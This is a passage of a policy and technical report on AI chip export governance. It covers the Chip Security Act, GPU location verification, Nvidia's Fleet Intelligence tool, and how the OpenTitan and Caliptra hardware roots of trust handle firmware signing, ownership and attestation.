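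Each new draft has also been less strict on industry. The 2025 bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring the mechanisms, and Rehman notes that the committee version of March 2026 allowed a year. That version required the mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and included a duty to report when one failed to rule out diversion. The June text limits the requirement to the Secretary's own earlier recommendations and says the final rule "may" include the reporting duty. The Secretary can also waive the requirements if foreign chips not covered by the law put US companies at an undue disadvantage.

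The June text doesn't require vendors to publish source code, give independent examiners access or keep a public record of updates. The Secretary must consult the public on the rules and send Congress an unclassified report on the proposed mechanisms, though it may have a classified annex. Later assessments must examine how easily owners could tamper with the mechanisms and whether the mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities. The Secretary can also demand essential information about the mechanisms from anyone involved in a chip's design or sale. This could give the US government information about the firmware that foreign owners lack. The clause on sharing information about the mechanisms expressly protects confidential intellectual property.

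It is also unclear who in the government would do the examining. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which assessed the committee version, estimates that carrying out the bill would take the equivalent of ten more employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Their tasks would be to finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write the reports, but not to review firmware.

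The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that afternoon, while the action line on The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* page lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The action line is better evidence of the final vote because it is the formal entry. The two accounts may differ because committees often take a voice vote on an amended text before a recorded vote on the bill.

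In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported that senior senators would put the bill into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Two other measures would go with it: the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by late September Nvidia and its rival AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions.

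Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, then signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed and that negotiators expected to release the defence bill within days. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to passage but not yet law. The final text was not public, so the Act's wording could still differ from Huizenga's June draft.

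### Whether location checks are feasible

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and the technology lobby group TechNet called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full feasibility review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster gave a different account that November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview in which he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. The account therefore depends on Foster's memory of private conversations, and as a sponsor he has an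 interest in it.

There are still good reasons to believe him. Transformer reports that researchers had already demonstrated timed location checks on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary rented cloud servers. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and helps to fund Transformer's publisher, told the outlet that Nvidia's documentation showed the necessary key was already in the processors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. It also estimated that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed near the world's data centres, at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

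The association's doubts may have been partly about the early version of the bill, which set a 180-day deadline for a mechanism it barely defined. "Feasible" is also ambiguous, because a check that works when the customer cooperates may fail against an owner who extracts the chip's key.

Petrie's point about the key is also relevant to the Chinese complaint, because a chip that can prove its identity by signing a fresh challenge has most of what a location check needs. The rest is a server that times the reply. Nvidia could therefore be truthful in denying that it had built a tracker, and American experts could also be right that tracking was nearly ready. In normal use, the owner's software has to pass the challenge to the chip and return the answer, so the ability to sign isn't enough to track a chip covertly.

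Some AI safety advocates think the bill requires too little. Rehman, a blogger who writes that she has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits would let an owner move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived, and compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections. She also wants the bill to require Commerce to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user, which is now optional, because a future AI treaty could use it. Foster, a sponsor of the location bill, also wants stricter controls, and told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU, which the chip would have to verify before it could connect. This control would work much like a kill switch, and Beijing can now quote Foster's support for it.

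### Nvidia's own monitoring software

Nvidia announced a fleet-monitoring tool in December 2025, later called Fleet Intelligence. The tool shows data-centre operators how their GPUs are performing at each site, so it could reveal which country the GPUs are in. Nvidia described it as optional software that customers would install themselves. An agent on the customer's machines sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service, and Nvidia said it planned to publish the agent's source code.

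On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use the tool to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers could use it to verify their chips' identity and location for US export audits, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

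The system already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location from server telemetry and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is a small share of the millions of GPUs Nvidia sells each year. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, and cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but the method could confuse Singapore with the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

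In 2025 Nvidia defended monitoring that ran with the user's "knowledge and consent". Neoclouds will know about Fleet Intelligence, but they must now consent to it as a condition of doing business with Nvidia. Nvidia announced this requirement publicly, so it doesn't contradict the company's denial of hidden functions. But it shows how quickly a vendor can make an optional feature mandatory without changing the chip.

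A published agent would let a neocloud's engineers see which readings it collects and compare them with the traffic leaving the building. It wouldn't show how Nvidia's servers determine location, or what Nvidia tells the US government. Regulators also couldn't fully trust its data, because the agent runs on a machine the customer controls, and a dishonest customer could feed it false readings. Only readings signed by the GPU itself would resist this, but those depend on closed firmware and fused keys, which a suspicious foreign owner can't examine.

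### Which of Beijing's objections openness could answer

The H20 complaint raised several concerns that need different evidence. Publishing the GPU's firmware in a form outsiders could rebuild and match to the signed files would largely address the claim that current firmware contains a tracker or a shutdown command, but it would not address the fear of hidden circuits.

The fear of future orders from Washington is harder to address. A public record of updates would help Chinese owners notice a new restriction, and they could refuse the update if the chip let them keep running the old version. But openness can't exempt Nvidia from US law, including any licensing rule of the kind Foster wants.

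Other Chinese objections have nothing to do with what is in a GPU. In July 2026 Beijing criticised all three measures attached to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One restricts chipmaking equipment and another bans sales outright, and disclosing firmware would not make either more acceptable to Beijing. China also wants to depend less on foreign chips, even trustworthy ones. Transformer mentions the rise of Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, and reported plans to triple China's production of AI chips within a year. A security scare about the H20 helped such companies, whether or not the officials behind it believed it.

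The timing of the summons fits both motives. It came soon after Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20, which competed with Chinese products, and within days of the White House plan that mentioned existing location features. The regulator could have made its motive easier to judge by stating what would clear the chip, such as a source-code review by a laboratory both sides accepted. If Nvidia had met that standard and Beijing had still discouraged purchases, industrial policy would have been the more likely explanation. Nvidia could also have offered such a review without waiting for Beijing to ask.

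Openness may matter more to buyers elsewhere. Opponents of the bill warn that customers who distrust tracked American chips could turn to Huawei, though Transformer judges that Huawei's products remain far behind in quality and scale. A cloud company in Malaysia has no national chipmaker to protect and will soon have to run Nvidia's monitoring software, so any questions it asks about the firmware beneath that software are probably sincere.

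## OpenTitan, a security chip with a public design

OpenTitan is a root of trust built as a separate security chip. It sits near the main processor on a circuit board, stores keys and checks the firmware the machine is about to run. Anyone can download its design, which Nvidia's customers can't do for the root of trust in their GPUs. OpenTitan is now in mass production, so it is a good case for studying how much people who rely on a chip can learn from a public design. A governance scheme could place it beside an AI chip, and designers are also adapting parts of it for Caliptra, which goes inside larger processors.

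Google launched the project with several partners in 2018 and announced it in November 2019, according to OpenTitan's timeline. One partner, lowRISC, a not-for-profit company in Cambridge, England, now maintains the design and runs the committees in which member companies agree on changes. Google's motive was much like a suspicious chip owner's. It had shipped devices with other companies' security chips since 2009, with little or no access to the source code, and by 2014 it had concluded that only a chip of its own would give it enough assurance (Google, *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon*, 2025).

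The engineers froze the RTL of the first chip, Earl Grey, in June 2023. Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chipmaker, began production in early 2025. Google announced in *OpenTitan shipping in production* on 4 March 2026 that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale.

Google said in the same post that it was preparing to use OpenTitan in its data centres and expected to do so "later this year". It is unclear whether it has. lowRISC's news page describes the chip as in production for Chromebooks and data centres. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, by Fraunhofer AISEC, the German institute that tested the chip, says in one paragraph that the chip will be in data centres "soon" and in another that it is already in servers. lowRISC's *Newsroom* lists the Chromebook launch among its 2026 announcements but does not list a data-centre launch. As of early December 2026,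 the deployment may well have started, but neither Google nor lowRISC has announced its completion.

### Who signs each stage

OpenTitan divides control of the firmware between two parties. The silicon creator holds the private keys that match the public keys the factory puts in the chip. The silicon owner holds the keys used to approve the later firmware. A buyer would normally become the silicon owner, but the role belongs to whoever holds those keys, and one company can be both creator and owner.

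| Stage | Who signs it | Who can change it after manufacture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROM | Nobody | Nobody |
| ROM extension | Silicon creator | Silicon creator |
| Bootloader | Silicon owner | Silicon owner |
| Kernel and applications | Silicon owner | Silicon owner |

At power-on, the ROM loads the ROM extension from flash memory, hashes it and checks the creator's signature. Earl Grey supports using two kinds of signature together: ECDSA, which is widely used, and SLH-DSA, which should also resist quantum computers (OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module*). The ROM extension then checks the bootloader against the owner's keys. Before handing over control, it locks the creator's part of the memory so the owner's code can't alter it. A later owner therefore has to trust the creator but none of the previous owners (OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*).

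The silicon creator can never change during the chip's life. Its public keys are stored in one-time-programmable memory, which has room for four of each kind. If a private key leaks, the factory can mark it as revoked in every chip it makes afterward, but this does not protect chips made before anyone knew of the leak.

### Ownership transfer

A company that sells a used server wants the buyer to control the security chip inside it, and the buyer wants the seller's keys gone. OpenTitan's draft protocol for this takes four steps:

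1. The current owner signs an unlock command with its unlock key. The command contains the chip's ID and a 64-bit random number that the chip replaces after every successful command, so nobody can replay it later or use it on another chip. The owner chooses whether the chip will accept any new owner or only one, whose public key it then includes. The chip restarts, and the ROM extension checks the signature and unlocks ownership.
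2. The new owner creates its own keys, on any equipment it likes, and writes the public ones to a spare page of the chip's memory in a signed configuration. The chip restarts again and the ROM extension checks the configuration.
3. The new owner loads its firmware into the unused half of the flash memory and asks the chip to boot it. If the chip finds no valid firmware there, it boots the old half, and the new owner can try again.
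4. Once the new firmware runs, the new owner signs an activation command. The chip makes the new configuration permanent and locks ownership.

From then on the ROM extension accepts only a bootloader that the new owner has signed, and the chip's attestations carry a new owner identity. The identity that the creator certified at the factory stays the same. A regulator could use that factory identity to follow a chip through several resales without holding any of the owners' keys.

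The creator can't start this process on a locked chip. The ROM extension checks the unlock command against the unlock key in the current owner's configuration, and the creator doesn't have the matching private key. An older specification, OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, lets the creator endorse a new owner, but only after the current owner has unlocked the chip. Its example is a customer who must unlock a chip before returning it for resale.

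Owners can restrict unlocking further. Someone who steals the unlock key could normally transfer the chip to a new owner. The draft protocol therefore has settings that let the key approve only changes by the same owner, or prevent it from unlocking the chip at all. The main owner key can then stay offline.

### What the creator can still do

The lock is a check that the ROM extension performs, and the creator signs the ROM extension. The creator could therefore sign a new version that skips the check, accepts a bootloader the owner never approved or quietly copies data. The rule that the creator can't unlock a chip holds only while the chip runs the published ROM extension or another version that keeps the rule. A government that could compel the creator's signature would gain the same power.

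The design makes a signed update somewhat harder to install unnoticed. OpenTitan has no internet connection of its own, so the update has to arrive through the surrounding machine or from somebody with physical access. In the current design, as in Nvidia's GPUs, the attestation keys also depend on firmware measurements, so a different ROM extension produces a new certificate. An owner who keeps a record of the expected values could notice the change, but one who accepts anything the creator has signed would not.

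The signer of a ROM extension can also tie the signature to particular chip IDs, which makes a targeted update easier. This is useful for test versions that must not spread, but a creator could use it to sign a special extension for one customer's chips while everyone else kept running the published one. Reviewers of the public source would find nothing wrong, because it would not include the altered version.

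Google claims in its March post that ownership transfer puts owners "in full control of your own update schedule" because they no longer need the chipmaker to co-sign their firmware. This is true of the bootloader and everything after it, but not of the ROM extension. It is still an improvement over chips whose vendor must approve every update. A suspicious owner should first ask who holds the creator keys for the Chromebook chip, since Google doesn't say in either of its production announcements.

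### A fixed owner for governance chips

OpenTitan also has a mode in which the factory assigns the chip a single silicon owner and disables ownership transfer. In this mode, the ROM extension includes the owner's bootloader keys.

This mode might well suit a governance design. Suppose a data-centre company buys an AI system with an OpenTitan chip and becomes the chip's silicon owner. The company can then replace all the firmware after the ROM extension, including any governance firmware there, and the chip will accept the replacement because its owner signed it. Attestation might reveal the change to a regulator but wouldn't prevent it. If the vendor or an inspection agency were the fixed silicon owner instead, the company would have no key that could remove the governance firmware.

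The buyer, however, would lose the protection that ownership transfer was meant to provide. It couldn't install firmware it had built itself, and it would depend on both the fixed owner and the creator. The fixed owner would also depend on the creator, since a new ROM extension could contain different owner keys.

One compromise would be to put the governance code in the ROM extension and leave the later stages to the buyer, who would then control everything except the part that enforces the rule. Another would be for the regulator and the buyer to share the owner key. OpenTitan already suggests that an owner might require several people to approve each use of this key, and the same arrangement could stop either side from changing the firmware alone. In both cases everyone still has to trust the creator, so a treaty that used such a chip would have to settle who holds the creator's keys as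 well as who owns the chip.

### Tests and bugs in public

Google says that tests cover more than 90% of the design and that over 40,000 of them run every night. The coverage figure combines code coverage, the share of the design's code that the tests exercise, and functional coverage, the share of situations on the engineers' own list that the tests have produced. A high score shows that the tests reached most of the logic, but a test can exercise faulty logic without detecting the fault, and the score doesn't account for situations missing from the list. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) gave the same figures nearly three years earlier, so they reflect a standard the project has maintained rather than recent progress.

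Closed chips may do as well on these measures, but outsiders can check OpenTitan's results because the test code is public and a dashboard shows each night's passes, failures and coverage for every block (OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions*). They can also read the next chip's design while it is still changing, whereas the Clipper chip's five reviewers had about a month to examine a finished cipher. lowRISC expects public work on the second generation of OpenTitan to continue through the first half of 2027 (*OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC*, 2026).

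By February 2025, though, OpenTitan had about 1.5 million lines of code, 500,000 of them describing hardware. Few owners could review that much code themselves, so most would rely on other people's reviews.

*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024), a paper on extending the chip, describes how researchers studied the controller of the one-time-programmable memory, where the chip keeps the creator's public keys, by tracking how information flows through the logic. They found a weakness, traced it to its source and wrote a hardware patch, which the project accepted. With a closed chip, they would have had no RTL to analyse or repair and could at best have reported odd behaviour.

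*An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) examined the project's public bug record more broadly and classified 52.9% of the bugs in the period studied as security bugs. The researchers sorted the bugs by hand and counted one as a security bug only when they were highly confident, so the true share could be higher. Security bugs needed more discussion than functional bugs, but the developers fixed them faster. Most of OpenTitan's logic exists for security, so the high share of security bugs doesn't mean the chip is bad. It also can't be compared with the share for closed chips, which could have more bugs but have no public record of them.

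Publishing the design also helps attackers, as *SYNFI* (2022) acknowledges. The paper covers fault attacks, in which someone disturbs a running chip, for instance with a laser, so that a check gives the wrong result. An attacker who has the RTL can work out which circuit to target. *SYNFI* proposes rigorously verifying the countermeasures before manufacture. This risk matters more for governance than for laptops because the likely attacker is the chip's owner, though a well-funded owner could probably reverse-engineer a closed design too.

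### The Fraunhofer evaluation

Google and lowRISC worked with Fraunhofer AISEC to test engineering samples and production chips, because tests on RTL can't show how a finished chip behaves under a laser. AISEC's staff etched and milled the package to expose the silicon, then used light emitted by the working circuits to locate the security-critical parts. They attacked those parts with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. They also tried side-channel analysis, which recovers secret keys from physical traces such as a chip's power use.

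The targets included the main processor core, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators. The tests assumed a very capable attacker with physical access to the chip, which is close to the threat a regulator would worry about. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests, so the laboratory had more help than most real attackers would get.

Fraunhofer AISEC has published very little about what it found. Its June 2026 announcement mentions "several hardening measures" without listing them. The institute has not published which attacks worked, how much effort they took or which weaknesses remain in the chips now in Chromebooks. The announcement says the improvements benefit "future tape-outs and deployments". A tape-out is the release of a design for manufacture, so some fixes may have come too late for existing chips. Fraunhofer's laboratory holds a certificate at the highest level of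 Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that certificate does not cover the chip. Fraunhofer has also joined the project as its testing partner, which makes it less independent.

An owner who wants to know how hard the chip is to break therefore relies on a respected laboratory's general assurance, much as buyers of the Clipper chip relied on the reviewers' verdict on Skipjack. The owner is better off in one respect, because the catalogue of physical tests is open and another laboratory could repeat and extend them. That laboratory would first need chips, and lowRISC's *OpenTitan* notes that Nuvoton's are "not open-market parts". It could take them out of Chromebooks or ask the companies for samples, though samples from the companies under suspicion would be weaker evidence.

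### What an open chip leaves unpublished

| Part | Public | Not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital logic | RTL, with generic versions of the low-level cells | The foundry's own cells and memories |
| Analog circuits | Their connections to the rest of the chip | The circuits themselves |
| Physical design | Nothing for the production chip | Netlist, layout and masks |
| Firmware | Reference firmware | Vendor-specific software |
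| Tests | Test code, nightly results, physical test catalogue | Fraunhofer's detailed findings |
| Documentation | Specifications and integration guidelines | Extra guides and certification documents for paying members |
| Keys | Formats and rules for deriving them | Private signing keys and each chip's secrets |

lowRISC openly tells prospective chip designers that they will need proprietary and usually closed analog circuits, foundry components such as memories, and vendor software. The low-level cells in the public repository are generic, and a manufacturer replaces them with versions for its own process (OpenTitan's *lowRISC Hardware Primitives*). Google's list of what the partners publish includes RTL, test code, integration guidelines and reference firmware, but not the production layout. Publishing the full layout would presumably expose the foundry's components as well. Without it,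 an outsider who examines a finished chip under a microscope has no official layout to compare it with.

The signing keys and the chips' own secrets have to stay private, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows. The foundry also keeps its cells private, as trade secrets, but this doesn't benefit the chip's users.

The analog circuits are the most worrying gap, because several security functions depend on them. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* describes a block that supplies the chip's clocks, power and raw random numbers, and contains the sensors that detect physical attacks. Nuvoton controls whether most of the block's countermeasures are on. If the random numbers were secretly predictable, someone who knew the pattern might be able to guess keys that the chip generated from them, and the public RTL would look the same. As with a trapdoor in Skipjack, statistical tests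 would probably not reveal the pattern.

Two chips with identical logic can also behave differently because of their settings. At boot, the ROM copies values for the analog block from one-time-programmable memory. The specification recommends that this memory also store the response to each sensor alert, which can range from halting at once to ignoring the alert. The source shows which settings are possible, but an owner also needs to know which ones the factory chose. The current design includes a measurement of this memory in the chip's attestation keys, which would help an owner who had trustworthy reference values to compare it with.

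A chip "based on OpenTitan" may not be open itself, because the project's Apache 2.0 licence lets a company modify the design, manufacture it and keep the changes private. According to lowRISC, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities they find in OpenTitan components to lowRISC and share their security fixes. The Act doesn't require them to publish the rest of their modified design, so a regulator that wanted an open root of trust in AI chips would have to require publication of the version actually manufactured.

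## Caliptra, an open security block inside closed processors

A separate security chip such as OpenTitan communicates with the main processor over wires on a circuit board. Someone with access to the board can insert a device that sends approved firmware to the security chip and different firmware to the processor. Caliptra makes this much harder by moving the root of trust inside the processor. It is a block of logic that chip designers copy into a larger chip, with its own small processor core, ROM, memory and cryptographic circuits.

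AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra. Shah (2022), in *Hardware Makers Standardize Server Chip Security With Caliptra*, reported its launch that October at a summit of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation group for open chip designs, now hosts the code. Google and Microsoft run clouds whose processors, network cards and drives have many different roots of trust, some proprietary, and they wanted one design that everybody could inspect and improve. Microsoft's *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security* presented Caliptra as a reusable block for CPUs, GPUs and accelerators.

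The project's specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, limits the core block to measuring firmware, proving the chip's identity and offering cryptographic services. It leaves firmware updates and recovery to other components because the designers reasoned that someone with physical access can easily defeat these functions wherever they are implemented. The RTL and firmware are public, and the designers expect vendors to use both unmodified.

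Outsiders have had to infer most of what they know about Nvidia's GPUs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) combines scattered sources with experiments and fills the remaining gaps with reasoned speculation. With Caliptra, outsiders can look up how the chip derives its keys.

### Recording firmware and refusing it

Caliptra can run in two modes. Version 1, which the project released in February 2024, has only passive mode, in which the surrounding chip manages its own boot and Caliptra keeps the record:

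1. At power-on, Caliptra and the surrounding chip both start from their own ROMs.
2. The surrounding chip passes Caliptra its firmware. Caliptra's ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it.
3. Each stage of the surrounding chip's firmware hashes the next stage, deposits the hash in Caliptra and then starts that stage.
4. When a remote verifier asks, Caliptra signs a report of the hashes it has collected.

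The surrounding chip may load some code before Caliptra's own firmware is running. Caliptra's ROM can store up to eight measurements from this period. If there are more, the chip must disable attestation until the next full restart, because the report would be incomplete.

In passive mode, Caliptra doesn't stop bad firmware from running. The surrounding chip may have its own secure boot that does, but that secure boot is usually closed. Caliptra also depends on the surrounding chip for accurate hashes. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit by the security company NCC Group, pointed out that Caliptra can't verify the code that loaded its own firmware. They concluded that the measurements really start with this code, not Caliptra.

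Version 2.0 introduced subsystem mode, which adds a second small processor for the vendor's own firmware. CHIPS Alliance's project slides, *Caliptra* (2025), date this version to April 2025. Another component on the circuit board sends Caliptra its firmware, then a manifest covering the rest of the chip's firmware. Caliptra authenticates the manifest and authorises the second processor's firmware before that processor may run it. The second processor then fetches the remaining firmware and submits each file to Caliptra for authorisation.

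A regulator could use passive mode to detect that an owner had replaced the governance firmware, and subsystem mode could stop the replacement from starting. Shavit's logging scheme needs both functions.

### Chips known to contain it

The clearest example by late 2026 is AMD's EPYC 9006 series of server CPUs, codenamed Venice. AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" among the series' new features. AMD (2026) announced on 21 May that it had begun ramping up production, and Digital Citizen's *AMD EPYC Venice Launches With Up to 256 Zen 6 Cores* reported that the first processors for the larger of the series' two sockets would ship in the fourth quarter. AMD doesn't give the Caliptra version, but the only post-quantum signature scheme it lists for the series is LMS. Caliptra has supported LMS since version 1, and version 2 added the newer ML-DSA. This suggests that Venice contains version 1 and therefore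 works in passive mode, though AMD's post-quantum entry may describe other parts of the processor.

Google (2024) describes Caliptra as part of its data-centre security for chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" (TPUs are Google's own AI accelerators), but doesn't name any chip models. Axiado, which makes chips that manage and secure servers, offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option.

No vendor appears to have publicly named an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra. AMD lists a "silicon root of trust" among the security features of its MI455X accelerator, launched in July 2026, along with support for SPDM, a standard protocol with which devices prove their identity and report measurements. It doesn't mention Caliptra. NVIDIA documents attestation keys held in internal or external roots of trust. Both companies helped found the Caliptra project, and either may have used the block without advertising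 it. But a regulator can't rely on Caliptra in a chip unless the vendor has confirmed it is there.

AMD developed the MI455X accelerator together with the Venice CPU. In a server that combines them, Caliptra would measure the CPU's firmware, but governance firmware on the accelerator would still depend on AMD's other root of trust.

### The identity chain

Caliptra gives a chip a series of keys. Each one certifies the next, and the later ones depend on the firmware.

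| Key | What the chip derives it from | Who certifies it | When it changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer identity (IDevID) | Device secret | Vendor's certificate authority | Never |
| Local identity (LDevID) | Device secret and the owner's random numbers | IDevID key | When the owner adds random numbers |
| First firmware key | Local identity's secret, the first-stage firmware, debug state and signing keys | LDevID key | When any of these changes |
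| Runtime firmware key | First firmware key's secret and the runtime firmware | First firmware key | When either changes |

The device secret comes from a random seed that the factory stores, scrambled, in the chip's fuses. Only Caliptra's hardware has the key to unscramble it. The specification describes this key as a class key in the RTL, so a vendor apparently has to add at least one secret to the public design before manufacture. At each cold boot, the hardware recovers the device secret, derives the manufacturer identity from it and immediately erases the secret. No software, including Caliptra's own firmware, ever has access to it.

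During manufacture, the chip produces a request containing its public identity key. The vendor's certificate authority signs this request, and outsiders rely on the resulting certificate as evidence that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The manufacturer identity is permanent, so a seed copied at the factory would be a lasting problem for the owner. Caliptra therefore lets the owner burn up to two 16-byte random numbers into spare fuses. After a restart the chip has a new local identity, which a thief with only the factory seed can't reproduce. The owner records the new key and then accepts only firmware keys that lead back to it.

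The owner has to be careful when first recording that key, because only the manufacturer identity authenticates it at that point, and a thief with the seed could use the same identity to authenticate a false key. CHIPS Alliance therefore tells owners to use a registration process that a remote impostor can't interfere with, such as one inside their own building. Adding random numbers is optional, and a second-hand buyer may find both slots already used.

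The last two keys tie the chip's identity to its firmware. Writing S₀ for the secret behind the local identity, the chip computes roughly

S₁ = HMAC(S₀, H(first-stage firmware) ‖ security state ‖ key hashes)

S₂ = HMAC(S₁, H(runtime firmware))

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret, so nobody can compute the output without the secret or recover the secret from the output. The chip derives the first firmware key from S₁ and the runtime key from S₂. The first-stage firmware hides S₁ before it starts the runtime firmware. Malicious runtime firmware therefore gets the S₂ that matches its own hash and cannot calculate the S₂ that the approved version would have received.

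The certificates for these keys contain SHA-384 hashes of the firmware. The certificate for the first firmware key also covers whether debugging is locked and whose keys signed the firmware. If someone unlocks debugging on a production chip, Caliptra clears its keys and replaces the device secret with a publicly known test value, so the chip can no longer pass as a normal one.

All of this begins with a certificate from the vendor. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October talk by engineers from Google and AMD on a specification that would let data-centre operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates. A regulator might use the same method to issue its own certificate to each chip. The chip would prove its existing identity when requesting the new certificate, so the regulator would normally still have to trust the vendor at that point.

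### Two signatures on Caliptra's firmware

The vendor packages Caliptra's firmware, and both the vendor and the owner sign the package. The factory burns hashes of the vendor's public keys into fuses, so Caliptra can check whether the vendor's signature is genuine. If a vendor key leaks, the chip can revoke it and use the next one.

By default, Caliptra checks the owner's signature with a public key taken from the firmware package itself. It keeps that key until the next cold boot and requires it for any update before then. This check alone doesn't stop a stranger from signing a package with a new key and loading it at the next cold boot. But the hash of the owner key goes into S₁ and into the certificate, so a remote verifier who knows the right key will notice the change.

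If the surrounding chip stores a hash of the owner's key in fuses and reports that hash to Caliptra, Caliptra won't boot its own firmware unless the owner has signed it with a matching key. A vendor, or a government that could give the vendor orders, couldn't install a new version of that firmware in the chip without the owner's approval. The fused hash covers a list of keys, so the owner can switch between them.

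This lets the owner veto firmware but not write it. Hot Chips (2023), an early presentation on the project, describes this as "vendor authored firmware only". An OpenTitan owner can replace everything after the ROM extension. An owner who dislikes Caliptra's firmware can only stay on an older version, and only while the chip still accepts it. The veto also depends on the surrounding chip's closed ROM reporting the fused hash correctly.

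A governance scheme could fuse the regulator's key hash into the chip in place of the owner's. The vendor and the regulator would then both have to approve each version of Caliptra's firmware, and the company operating the chip would lose its veto. This requirement covers only Caliptra's own firmware, so in passive mode it would not give the regulator a veto over governance firmware running elsewhere in the chip.

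### One changed byte of governance firmware

Suppose an accelerator contains Caliptra in passive mode. The accelerator's governance firmware runs on another processor in the chip and allows 10 hours of unlicensed work. The firmware stores this limit as the byte 0A. The owner gets the chip to load a copy in which that byte is FA, which raises the limit to 250 hours.

1. The preceding firmware stage hashes the altered file with SHA-384. The result is 384 bits long, and on average about 192 of them differ from the approved hash.
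2. That stage deposits the new hash in Caliptra, which adds it to a measurement register. The register's final value also changes completely.
3. Caliptra's own firmware is the same as before, so its identity keys, firmware keys and certificates are too.
4. The regulator's server sends a nonce. Caliptra signs the nonce and the register value with a key that the server can trace to the vendor's certificate.
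5. The signature is valid and the server recognises the chip, but the register value isn't on the list of approved values. The chip fails the check.

Caliptra can also derive a separate key from the recorded measurements for other parts of the chip to use. The altered byte would then change that key as well as the report. In subsystem mode, the altered file should fail Caliptra's authorisation check, so the chip wouldn't run it.

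If the changed byte were in Caliptra's runtime firmware instead, the existing signatures would no longer match and Caliptra would refuse to load the firmware. If the vendor signed the new version, and the owner did too where the fuses required it, S₁ would stay the same but S₂ would change. The chip would have a new runtime key and a certificate containing the new hash.

The server can detect that a file changed but not what the change does, so it can't tell a one-byte bug fix from a one-byte increase in the limit. For every legitimate update, somebody has to give the regulator a new approved value and a reason to trust it, which is much easier if the regulator can rebuild the file from source.

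Step 1 also relies on the preceding stage to hash the file correctly. A malicious stage could submit the old hash and run the altered file. The specification's threat table includes manipulated measurements sent by the surrounding chip but lists no countermeasure. The accuracy of the final report therefore depends on every earlier stage, back to the surrounding chip's ROM, and most of that code is closed in today's accelerators.

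### Audits, proofs and a trademark

Microsoft hired NCC Group to examine Caliptra in August and September 2023, before the first release. Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing the ROM and firmware, referring to the RTL when needed. They reported 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational, with none critical. Not all 26 are vulnerabilities, since the informational findings included outdated software libraries and mismatches between comments and code. According to the report's summary, all were correctly fixed by 13 October, but the detailed table lists one informational finding as an accepted risk.

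One of the high-risk flaws was in the ROM's firmware check. A malicious component elsewhere in the chip could have made Caliptra verify a clean file and then run a different one. The auditors found this flaw in time for a fix before the first release. The other high-risk flaw could have made an attestation contain a public key that didn't match the key used to sign it.

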